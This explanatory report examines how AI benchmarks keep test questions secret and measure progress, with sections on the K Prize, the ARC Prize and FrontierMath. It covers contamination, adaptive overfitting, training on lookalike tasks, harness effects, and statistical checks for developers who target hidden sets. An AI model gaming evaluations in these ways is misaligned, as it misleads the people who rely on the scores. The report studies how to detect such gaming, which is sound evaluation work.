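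A score of 7.5% is very low, but the contest admitted only open-source code and models with published weights, so it did not measure the best commercial systems of early 2025. It is also a poor guide to current ones.

### Small tests, uneven rounds and delay

Organisers who must build a new test in a few months usually end up with a small one. With 9 successes in 120 (7.5%), the 95% Wilson confidence interval, which suits low counts, runs from about 4% to 14%. The winner was also the best of a large field. If all 616 teams had equally good systems and independent luck, one would be expected to fix nine issues even if each system's true success rate were only a little over 2%. This calculation exaggerates the role of luck, because the real teams surely differed in ability and some may not have produced a working entry. The winner's true success rate was still probably below 7.5%.

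Noise also affects who reaches the 90% threshold for the $1 million prize. On another test of 120 issues, a system would need to fix 108. A system with a true success rate of 87% would do so about one time in five, and the chance that somebody wins by luck grows with the number of such systems entered.

Comparisons between rounds are harder still. Suppose the best score in a second round of 120 issues were 15%, twice as high as in the first. The standard error of the difference would be

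√(0.075 × 0.925 / 120 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 120) = 0.041

The increase of 7.5 points would be about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. This calculation also assumes that both sets of issues come from the same source and are equally hard on average. If the new issues were easier, scores could double without any improvement in the systems. Organisers could check this by rerunning the first-round winner on the new issues.

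CASP has the same difficulty, because its targets depend on what laboratories are working on. The 2026 round focused on areas where current methods do badly, such as the complexes that antibodies form with their targets. Where possible, the assessors also apply the previous round's criteria, which separates the effect of a new scoring method from a change in performance but does not correct for harder proteins. The organisers describe large jumps in accuracy in 2020 and 2022 and a possible plateau in 2024, but comparisons between those rounds need to allow for the changing targets.

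A continuously updated test reduces the delay but not the unevenness. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) describes SWE-bench-Live, which automatically collects recent issues and sets up the software needed to run them. Researchers can test a model on issues newer than its training data without holding a contest, but two models tested six months apart may be given different issues.

Formal contests are much slower. The K Prize published its result more than four months after entries closed, six weeks later than planned. CASP17 scheduled its assessment for the end of November, seven months after it released the first sequences. AI companies may release several new models in that time, so the published ranking often covers systems their developers have already replaced.

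### Publishing the test afterwards

Once the final scores are in, organisers can publish the questions without affecting the contest, because the entries are already frozen. The only drawback is that they can't use the same questions again. CASP publishes all the predictions and numerical results, and the experimental structures also become public, so outsiders can recalculate the scores. CAR-bench's organisers had not decided whether to release the hidden tasks when they published the rules.

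The main benefit of releasing a test is that other people can check it for errors. If the test stays secret, outsiders cannot tell whether an agent failed because the task was hard or because the marking was wrong. The withheld questions of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath also had this problem.

Tests built from GitHub issues contain many such errors. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a review of all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. Automated checks flagged possible faults, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging them and testing repairs. The cleaned version has 642 tasks, 12% fewer. The paper also notes that as agents improve, faulty tasks account for a growing share of the remaining failures, so errors that hardly mattered at first can eventually distort the ranking of the best agents.

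One review is unlikely to find every fault. *PAIChecker* (2026) looks for tasks in which the original human fix did not match the issue, for example because the programmer also changed several other things. An agent that solves only the stated problem may then fail the tests. PAIChecker flagged 281 of 644 tasks from SWE-Gym, a related collection. SPICE, an earlier automated checker with different criteria, flagged 143 of the 644, and only 78 tasks appeared on both lists. Some of these flags are probably mistaken, but the small overlap suggests that reviewers with different methods find different faults.

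The K Prize adapted SWE-bench's method of collecting issues, so its test could contain similar errors. The winning system failed on 111 of the 120 issues. If the organisers released these issues with the tests used for scoring, outsiders could check how many a competent programmer could have fixed from their descriptions alone.

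## ARC Prize: levels of secrecy for test tasks

The ARC Prize Foundation tests commercial models, which companies release all year round, so it cannot wait for answers that appear after a deadline, as the organisers of CASP and the K Prize do. It writes its tasks in advance and divides them into a public set, a semi-private set that it sends to the companies whose models it tests, and a private set that almost nobody sees.

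In April 2024, AI researcher François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the nonprofit that runs the ARC Prize, an annual contest on a series of reasoning tests that Chollet began in 2019. The nonprofit also maintains the tests.

### Puzzles, games and who sees them

Each task in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the test-taker has to find it and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its newest test, people need about 30 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-1 task and about five minutes for one from ARC-AGI-2.

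ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, gets no instructions, and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs:

level score = min(1.15, *h* / *a*)²

Here *a* is the number of actions the model took, and *h* is the number taken by the middle-ranking human tester among those who completed the level. A model that needs twice as many actions as that tester gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more within a game, and the final score is the average over all games. A score of 60% therefore does not mean the model finished 60% of the games.

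The table shows the three sets, with the numbers that the foundation gives in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) and *ARC-AGI-3*.

| Set | Who sees the tasks | Main use | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Practice and demonstration | 400 training tasks | 25 games |
| Semi-private | The foundation and the companies whose models it tests | Scores for commercial models | 120 tasks | 55 games |
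| Private | A few trusted parties | Final contest scores | 120 tasks | 55 games |

The semi-private set dates from 2024, when the foundation opened a leaderboard for systems that use commercial models (ARC Prize, *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*). Without a separate set, testing these systems would have sent the contest's own tasks to outside companies.

### Contest entries run offline

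Contest entrants submit programs through Kaggle, which runs them without an internet connection, so a program can read the hidden tasks but cannot send them to anyone or call a commercial model such as GPT or Claude. Under rules ARC Prize introduced in 2025, the live leaderboard shows scores on the semi-private set, and the foundation reports private-set scores only once, after the contest closes. Kaggle contests usually split public and private scores this way.

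Entrants must also publish their solutions before they receive official private scores. ARC Prize kept this rule for all the 2026 contests and requires a licence that lets anyone reuse the entrant's own code. A team must therefore decide whether to share its method before it knows whether it has won. Publication lets other researchers check a winning program for tricks that work only on this benchmark.

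These conditions protect the tasks well but exclude the strongest models. Companies do not publish those models, and the models would not fit on Kaggle's hardware, which in 2025 was worth about $50 per entry.

Offline programs have still improved quickly. The best scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks in 2025. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest with 91.25% and that four teams passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same winning score. With 120 tasks, the standard error of that score is about 2.6 percentage points, so Chen's system passed the threshold by about 2.4 standard errors.

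Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 to the first eligible agent to score 100%, and nobody has claimed it. The two contests together drew 98,208 entries from 8,466 teams.

### The rules for commercial models

Commercial models run on their providers' servers, so ARC Prize has to send them the tasks. Its main protection is a zero data retention agreement, which its testing policy required from every provider as of November 2026. It also signs confidentiality agreements where they apply, and it does not give models web search, because a search query could put a hidden task on the web. It cannot control everything that happens on the provider's side, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes a commercial model as a black box that may be using tools of its own.

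The foundation chooses which models to test. To be eligible, a commercial provider must earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with many paying customers has to make its models good at more than one benchmark. The foundation's donors include AI companies, but donors get no access to hidden tasks and no say over testing or publication. Staff and board members with an interest in a company take no part in decisions about its models.

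Several rules limit what a provider can gain from testing. The foundation uses a single run rather than an average of several. It tells providers not to treat the evaluation as a development tool or expect repeated feedback. It publishes a score within 30 days of a model's release, or within 30 days of finishing the test if the model is already public. This stops a company from holding back a bad score for a released model, though it can apparently keep the result private if it never releases the model.

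If the foundation suspects that someone has targeted the hidden tasks or otherwise manipulated a result, it investigates with advice from a panel of three outside academics. It can remove the score, announce the removal, and bar the offender from future tests, permanently if necessary.

The policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but the foundation has not kept to this. ARC Prize acknowledged in a June 2026 thread, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, that one model had gone over the cap, and it promised a hard limit per game. Three months later, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it listed runs that cost between $17,332 and $48,090. Scores would be hard to compare if the foundation stopped one model at the cap and let another continue, though extra spending doesn't make a score wrong.

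The single-run rule also lets a model take the test more than once, because the foundation often tests a model at several levels of reasoning effort and each level is a separate run. GPT-6 Astra went through the 55 semi-private games at least eight times, and the headline figures were its best scores. In one of the two test setups, it scored 99.9% at high effort and 98.6% at maximum effort. More effort should not make a model worse, so chance probably shifts scores by about a percentage point between runs.

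Providers also have some influence over testing through the time they allow for it. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives an ARC-AGI-3 score at only one effort level because the testing window was short.

### Allowed gaps between public and hidden scores

Individual researchers can post scores on a separate community leaderboard. The foundation does not normally check these scores, but it selects a few exceptional open-source systems to verify. The researcher supplies a Kaggle notebook that runs in under 12 hours, and the foundation reviews the code for anything that might record or leak tasks. Unlike a contest entry, the system may call commercial models.

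The foundation then compares the system's public and semi-private scores and accepts the result if they differ by no more than 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 or 15 on ARC-AGI-3. A system that had memorised the public tasks should do much worse on the semi-private ones and fail this check.

The three-point limit is very tight for a test with 120 tasks, since it allows a difference of fewer than four tasks. Suppose a system's true success rate is 50%. The standard error of its semi-private score is

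√(0.5 × 0.5 / 120) = 0.046

Even if the public score were exact, a system that hadn't cheated would fail the check about half the time, or about a quarter of the time at a true rate of 90%. The real failure rate should be lower because the foundation has matched the two sets for difficulty, but a failed check on ARC-AGI-2 is still weak evidence of cheating.

The foundation also tracks how the gap between public and semi-private scores changes over the years. If models' lead on the public tasks shrinks, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. This check stops working once models approach 100% on both sets, and ARC Prize's *Results* listed many models at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 by November 2026.

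### Claude Fable 5 and the 30-day copies

In June 2026 the foundation turned down Claude Fable 5, a leading model, because of its data retention rule. Anthropic released the model on 9 June as one of its "covered models", for which it keeps prompts and replies for at least 30 days by default. This rule affected customers who had arranged for zero data retention. Anthropic records every access to the stored data in a log that reviewers cannot alter. It deletes the data automatically after 30 days, unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

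According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a newsletter report from that month, the foundation declined to run its verified tests on these terms but said it would publish scores if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

The foundation did eventually test Fable 5. By 22 November its results table listed the model at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, with no score on ARC-AGI-3. The table also included scores for two successors, Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Neither the table nor the testing policy explains what had changed. The policy still required zero data retention from every provider, and Anthropic's list of covered models still included Fable 5 after Fable 5.1 was released at the end of August. Anthropic describes 30-day retention as the default, so it may have made an exception for the foundation, which would be consistent with both sets of rules, but outsiders cannot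 confirm this.

A company that stores prompts for 30 days does not necessarily train on them. Zero retention mainly protects against accidents and later temptation. If the provider keeps no copy, an employee cannot look at the tasks and an automated process cannot add them to a training set.

Scale AI, a data-labelling company that runs its own leaderboards with private questions, has had a rule that it lists a model only if the developer has not encountered the prompts before the test. A developer that secretly kept the questions instead of deleting them would gain nothing, because its later models could not appear on that leaderboard.

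Scale AI's rule would remove most entries from the ARC Prize leaderboard. Between 21 July and 12 November 2026, the foundation added seven Google models with ARC-AGI-2 scores to its results table. At most one of them could have been Google's first contact with the tasks, so the rule would exclude at least six. Under that rule, an organiser would need new questions for every model to follow each company's progress. The foundation instead accepts some exposure and releases a new version of its benchmark roughly once a year.

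### How the old private set wore out

The private set of ARC-AGI-1 was open to adaptive overfitting for years. Entrants competed on the same 100 hidden tasks in a Kaggle contest in 2020, two contests run by Lab42 in 2022 and 2023, and the first ARC Prize in 2024. By then, they had received roughly 10,000 scores on those tasks. That estimate may be low, because ARC Prize (2024) counted 17,789 entries in the 2024 contest alone, although some may have crashed without producing a score.

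The coin-toss attack does not work on these puzzles. There are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to fill a 10 by 10 answer grid with ten colours, so random answers would score zero every time. But entrants could still learn about the hidden tasks from their scores. The 2020 winner solved about 20% of the tasks with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations, such as rotating or recolouring a shape. If a team adds an operation and its score rises by one point, it learns that one of the hidden tasks probably needs that operation. Over several contests, some of the operations that teams keep will be ones that suit these 100 tasks in particular.

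Some of what entrants learned in this way would also help on new tasks, so it is hard to estimate how much the scores were inflated. The top score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 contest. That increase is about 3.3 times the standard error of the difference, too large to be luck alone. Better methods, especially programs that keep training on each task's examples during the test, probably account for much of the increase. The 2025 rules removed most of the problem for later private sets, because entrants now see their private scores only when they can no longer change their programs.

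### Training on lookalike tasks

Limiting feedback and keeping tasks secret both fail against a developer who can produce good imitations of the test. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation describes how this could work:

1. A model writes new tasks in the style of the public ones.
2. The model tries to solve them.
3. A program checks the answers.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then starts again.

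A model trained on millions of such tasks has practised on something close to almost any task the organiser is likely to write. It may do well on a hidden set that nobody has leaked, without being any better at unfamiliar problems. The foundation believes this happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it.

The foundation's published evidence is a line from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC tasks reach a model as grids of numbers, and the colours are only a convention for displaying them to people. The prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours, but Gemini correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta.

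Gemini could hardly have guessed this, so it must have learned the colour code from ARC material. But the public tasks have been online since 2019, and a model could learn the colours from the web pages and software that display them. The remark therefore shows that Gemini recognised the kind of puzzle. It does not show that Google generated lookalikes, and it is not evidence that hidden tasks had leaked. The foundation presents the remark as one piece of evidence.

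The contest gives a better idea of how much generated tasks can help. The winning team in 2025, from the chip company Nvidia, openly trained a small model on them, also let it learn from each task during the test, and scored 24%. Training on lookalike tasks evidently helped the small model win, but adding it was not yet enough to solve the benchmark. The effect on frontier models could be very different, because they are much larger and have had far more training.

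ARC-AGI-3 makes imitation harder. It has only 25 public games, and the foundation designed the private ones to use different mechanics. The foundation also checked that its games differed from each other, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. It never reports scores on the public games on the official leaderboard, since anyone can reach 100% on them by replaying a person's moves.

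The same suspicion arose again in July 2026, four months after the release, when Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, compared with a previous record of 7.8%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public and could have trained it on similar games, though nothing shows that it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game with a less familiar combination of rules.

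Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on games of the same type. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that one bad result could be a fluke and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Both points are reasonable, and Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly. Separating general ability from practice would require a comparison on many games in unfamiliar formats.

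The foundation wants its official scores to reflect models not specially prepared for the test, but it cannot inspect companies' training data. Its policy sets sanctions for attempts to target the hidden sets, though it is unclear whether training on millions of home-made imitations would count.

### Are the public games easier or harder?

The foundation has been inconsistent about how difficult the public ARC-AGI-3 games are. In its paper, dated 20 April 2026, it describes them as easier than the hidden games for both people and AI, and says this was intentional. In its November policy, it describes them as harder than the semi-private games and expects models to score higher on the semi-private set. The policy does not mention the change.

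The most likely explanation is that the paper reflects the designers' intentions and the policy reflects later results. When the paper came out, the best models scored below 1%, which was too low to compare the two sets. By late July, all the tested models together had finished only 6 of the 25 public games, while Opus 5 alone had scored 30.2% on the semi-private set. This is weak evidence, because a model earns partial credit for finishing some of a game's levels. The policy is still the better guide to current AI scores because it is newer, though the public games may be easier for people.

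The reversal exposes a flaw in the 15-point limit, which is the same whichever set of games a system does better on. If an ordinary system should do better on the semi-private games, one that does 14 points better on the public games has probably adapted to them, but it would pass. A stricter limit on gaps that favor the public games would catch it.

The reversal also changes how to interpret the gap over time. A leak from the semi-private set would narrow the gap on the older tests but widen it on ARC-AGI-3, where a narrowing gap could mean that developers had overfitted the public games.

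### One model, two scores

A model needs software, called a harness, to play a game. The harness shows the model each new position, keeps its notes and passes on its moves. At first the foundation gave every model the same short prompt and carried the model's whole reply over to the next turn. The foundation regarded this as having no harness, and excluded more elaborate software because a cleverly designed harness can contain a person's solution to the game.

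The foundation had good evidence for that concern. It took harnesses that researchers had built with three public games in mind and tested them on public games the researchers had not seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but it scored 0% on another game with or without the harness.

But the minimal setup also affected scores. Reasoning models work through a problem in hidden text before they reply, and software that carries over only the reply discards that text after every move. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI argued that this had made GPT-5.6 Sol look much weaker than it was. The company turned on two settings in its own service. One kept the model's earlier reasoning, and the other, called compaction, condensed long conversations so that they still fitted into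 the model's memory. GPT-5.6 Sol then finished all six levels of one public game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

Chollet replied that he rejected harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of it, but accepted general settings that every customer could use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The Decoder interpreted this as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

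The foundation now uses two harnesses and labels their results separately. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model provider's features for keeping reasoning and condensing long conversations. The table combines the foundation's figures with those in Faisal's report.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
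| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The foundation's results table does not list the harness used for Fable 5.2's score of 97.7%, but the table's figures for the other three models are their Provider Adapter scores.

At the same effort level, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. Even if the game scores varied as much as possible, the standard error of this difference over 55 games would be 6.7 points, so luck in the choice of games cannot explain the gap. At maximum effort, the run with the Provider Adapter also cost less, $17,332 compared with $26,098, presumably because the model did not have to work out the same things again on every turn.

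The choice of harness also changes which model comes first. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 10.9 points with the Standard harness and trails it by 2.3 with the Provider Adapter. Neither lead is certain from the published averages alone, because the standard error could be as high as 8 points for the Standard harness comparison and 2 for the Provider Adapter one. Scores for each game would allow a more precise comparison.

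The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to someone choosing a model to use, because customers get those features too. The Standard score is better for comparing models under the same conditions, but it partly measures how well a model writes notes to itself. In the June thread, the foundation announced a new prompt for the Standard harness that explicitly invited models to carry information forward. It said it would not retest the six models already on the leaderboard because that would cost about $40,000.

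The Provider Adapter also complicates the retention rule, because either the provider has to store the model's reasoning between moves for the length of a game, or the foundation has to store it in a form it cannot read. The policy calls this stored reasoning opaque but does not specify who holds it or when they delete it.

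## FrontierMath: a benchmark whose funder holds most of the questions

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems on which its own models compete for first place. It also owns the 300 core problems and has the solutions to most of them. Donors to the ARC Prize, by contrast, get no access to its hidden tasks.

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, built FrontierMath with more than 70 mathematicians and runs the official tests. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, problems in Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, while Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. A Tier 4 problem can take an expert weeks to solve (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*).

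### How Epoch tests a model

The model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* allows it up to a million tokens per problem, and once it reaches 660,000 it has to answer in its next message. A correct answer earns one point. Most answers are large whole numbers or complicated expressions, which software can mark and a model is very unlikely to guess.

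The software marks only the answer, so a model can get credit without a proof. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Jay Pantone, who wrote two of the Tier 4 problems, found the models' solutions valid but noted that both used numerical shortcuts he had not intended.

Epoch tests most commercial models on their developers' own servers. This exposes the problems to those developers, so Epoch sometimes takes extra precautions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says that Epoch ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on another firm's servers for data security. To test a Google research system, Epoch's staff entered the problems and collected the answers, and the developers could not see the problems or the system's work during the test. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that this system solved 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems. It had no limit on computing effort,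 so its score is not directly comparable with scores from Epoch's usual setup.

Technical faults can also lower a score. When Epoch tested xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, network errors affected 8 of the 48 Tier 4 problems. Epoch generally had to count such problems as wrong, and Grok 4 scored 2%. xAI had paid for the evaluation, but Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and kept control over what it published.

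### The dispute of January 2025

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming OpenAI. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a FrontierMath score of over 25%, and Epoch added a line to its paper thanking the company for its support. Epoch did not yet disclose that OpenAI owned the problems and could read the solutions.

After critics raised the matter online in January 2025, Epoch AI set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and had access to their statements and solutions, except for a 50-problem holdout set that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

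Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but got it only shortly before the o3 launch. The agreement allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but many never heard this. Epoch conceded that it should have told them more systematically, and promised to disclose funding and data access from the start in future.

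Some critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements and taken care not to leak the problems, believing that no AI company would have them. Some contributors might have refused to help if they had known that one would.

Others worried about how OpenAI could use the problems. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning in language models, reports that Epoch and OpenAI publicly stressed a verbal agreement that barred OpenAI from training on them. Critics replied that an unwritten promise is hard to enforce. They also pointed out that OpenAI could keep its promise and still overfit adaptively by choosing training methods that raised its FrontierMath scores, which its rivals could not do.

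Epoch's lead mathematician said at the time that he personally believed OpenAI's o3 result was genuine, but that Epoch could not vouch for the result until it had run its own test. No public evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke the agreement.

### What OpenAI can see

"Holdout" has meant different things in different parts of the benchmark. Of the original 300 problems, 50 were holdouts, and Epoch planned to give OpenAI their statements but not their solutions. For Tier 4, which OpenAI commissioned later, Epoch withholds both the statements and the solutions of the holdout problems. The table, from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, shows how the private problems were split before the June 2026 correction.

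| Part | Private problems | OpenAI has the statement | OpenAI has the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

OpenAI therefore had 94% of the statements and 78% of the solutions. The correction removed a few problems from each part, so the current numbers will be slightly lower.

A company that has only a problem's statement can still pay a mathematician to solve it, write similar problems and train on those, or, now, ask its own models for the solution. Withholding the solutions in Tiers 1 to 3 gave real protection in early 2025, when models solved few of these problems, but gives little protection now that they solve most of them. The Tier 4 holdout gives stronger protection, though OpenAI's servers still receive the held-out statements whenever Epoch tests an OpenAI model.

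### How large a gap the holdout can detect

Epoch can look for misuse much as the ARC Prize does, by checking whether an OpenAI model does better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI holds than on the held-out ones. But a small holdout makes the comparison imprecise. For a model that solves half the problems, the standard error on 50 of them is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.071

or about 7 percentage points. The score on the other problems has some uncertainty too. With 53 solutions held out and 237 in OpenAI's hands, the standard error of the difference is

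√(0.25 / 53 + 0.25 / 237) = 0.076

The measured gap would have to reach about 15 points to be statistically significant. Epoch would miss a true gap of that size about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink a measured gap as to widen it. The true gap would have to be about 21 points for Epoch to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. A company could therefore raise its overall score on Tiers 1 to 3 by 12 points through misuse and have an even chance of going undetected.

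Tier 4 has 20 problems in one group and 28 in the other, so the standard error of the gap between their scores is almost 15 points, and the gap would have to reach about 29 points to be statistically significant.

Epoch has published several such comparisons for OpenAI's models:

| Model and part | Problems with solutions held by OpenAI | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (solved in either of two runs) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
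| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Only the last row shows the pattern that misuse would produce. Its 10-point gap is 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a true gap of almost 25 points.

In Tier 4, all three models did better on problems that OpenAI had never been given. Epoch AI was fair to describe the GPT-5.2 Pro result as "no evidence of over-fitting", but the gap is large enough to suggest that the held-out problems are easier. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a probability of about 3% that a split as uneven as GPT-5.2 Pro's would arise by chance. For GPT-5.4 Pro the probability is about 7%, so Epoch was right to call that difference not significant. The three results are not independent,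 because related models took the same test.

If the held-out problems are easier than the rest, they could hide misuse. A model might gain ten points on the other problems from having seen their solutions and still score lower on them than on the holdout. Epoch could check for this by publishing the same split for models from Google and Anthropic, which do not have the solutions. If those models did better on the holdout by an even larger margin, it would suggest that OpenAI's models had some help with the rest. Epoch could publish this comparison without disclosing any of the problems.

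### The two scores for o3

Epoch published its own o3 result on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The model solved about 10% of the problems, whereas OpenAI had announced a figure of over 25% in December (TechRepublic, *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?*).

Epoch suggested three possible reasons for the difference between its result and OpenAI's. OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, allowed more computing, or tested on different problems. Its run may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch's used 290. In a comment quoted in *Don’t over update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch also mentioned majority voting, in which a model attempts a problem many times and submits its most common answer.

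The difference in problem sets probably explains only part of the gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the 290-problem set included all 180 and o3 failed the other 110, it would still have scored 15.5%.

A model's score can depend heavily on the number of attempts it gets. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 in a single run and 46% at least once over 32 runs. A voting system would not capture all of that improvement, because it has to pick an answer without access to the correct one.

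The lower score is weak evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI had trained o3 on the solutions. OpenAI held the solutions to most of the problems in Epoch's test, and a model that had memorised them should have done well with any harness. The announced score was still misleading for anyone who expected the product to perform as well.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

Few people are allowed to read a secret test, so mistakes can survive for years. Epoch originally estimated that 7% of FrontierMath problems had an ambiguous statement, a wrong stored answer or an incorrect marking program. In October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems, but cautiously assumed an error rate of 10%.

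While evaluating GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, Epoch also found a faulty marking program for one Tier 4 problem and an error in the statement of another. It regraded the old answers to the first problem and reran the stronger models on the second. GPT-5.2 Pro gained credit for both, which together raised its score by 4 percentage points.

That spring, Epoch used AI to review the whole benchmark. On 11 May it announced that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and said it believed most of the flags were valid. After people had checked the problems thoroughly, Epoch released a second version on 12 June, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. The new version has 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4, of which 12 are public.

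Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical. The ranking of models stayed similar, but all scores rose, as one would expect if most of the faulty problems had been unsolvable for every model.

The errors also led Epoch to misjudge what models could do. By October 2025, models had solved 57% of the private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 at least once. Epoch predicted that further runs of the same models would not raise this above 70%, and concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably beyond them. As one check, it gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and GPT-5 solved none of them.

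A problem with a wrong stored answer would produce the same result. The later review found errors in 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, which left about 57% sound, almost exactly the share that models had already solved. The match is partly a coincidence, because models had surely not solved every sound problem and may have earned credit on some faulty ones. But many problems probably looked too hard for AI only because they contained errors.

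Scores from the two versions are therefore hard to compare. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the old Tiers 1 to 3, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the new ones in June. If faulty problems never earned credit, GPT-5.4 Pro had already solved about 87% of the sound problems. That assumption is extreme, but it shows why the jump from 50% to 87% is weak evidence of how much better Fable 5 is.

### Current scores

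Fable 5 also led Tier 4 in June, with 88%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% for the model of that name, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported that by 12 September, AI had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once and Epoch considered the tier saturated. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* puts GPT-6.1 Sol first, with 100% in a run by Epoch dated 29 September.

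These scores largely settle the old question about OpenAI's access, at least for Tier 4. Of the 41 remaining problems, 13 to 20 should be ones Epoch withheld from OpenAI, depending on which problems it removed in June. A model that misses at most one problem in the tier must have solved all but at most one of the withheld problems, so memorised solutions to the problems OpenAI holds cannot explain its score. Memorised solutions could still have contributed to earlier scores, when models solved only part of the test.

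### Checking a test without publishing it

Epoch's 2026 review shows that an organiser can find many errors while keeping the problems private. But AI reviewers may make the same mistakes as the models being tested. The person who wrote one unsolved Tier 4 problem thinks models fail it because they rely on a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. An AI reviewer might make the same assumption and report that the stored answer is wrong. If the organiser then changed the answer, scores would rise because wrong answers were being marked correct. A person therefore needs to check the problem whenever an AI reviewer disagrees with the answer key.

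Models' answers can also point to errors in the questions. FrontierMath answers are so specific that two models are very unlikely to arrive at the same one by chance. If models from different companies give the same answer and the marking program rejects it, either they made the same mistake or the problem is faulty, so the problem is worth checking. Several models had correctly answered a public sample problem as written before Epoch noticed in January 2026 that the statement contained an error. That problem had been public for almost 11 months, so publishing a question does not guarantee that anyone will check it properly.

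Epoch has also shown several problem authors the models' solutions, which can reveal unintended shortcuts. But an author may not know all the relevant literature. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem after apparently finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work, and the problem's author had never heard of the preprint. A reviewer from the same specialty might have caught the shortcut before the problem went into the test.

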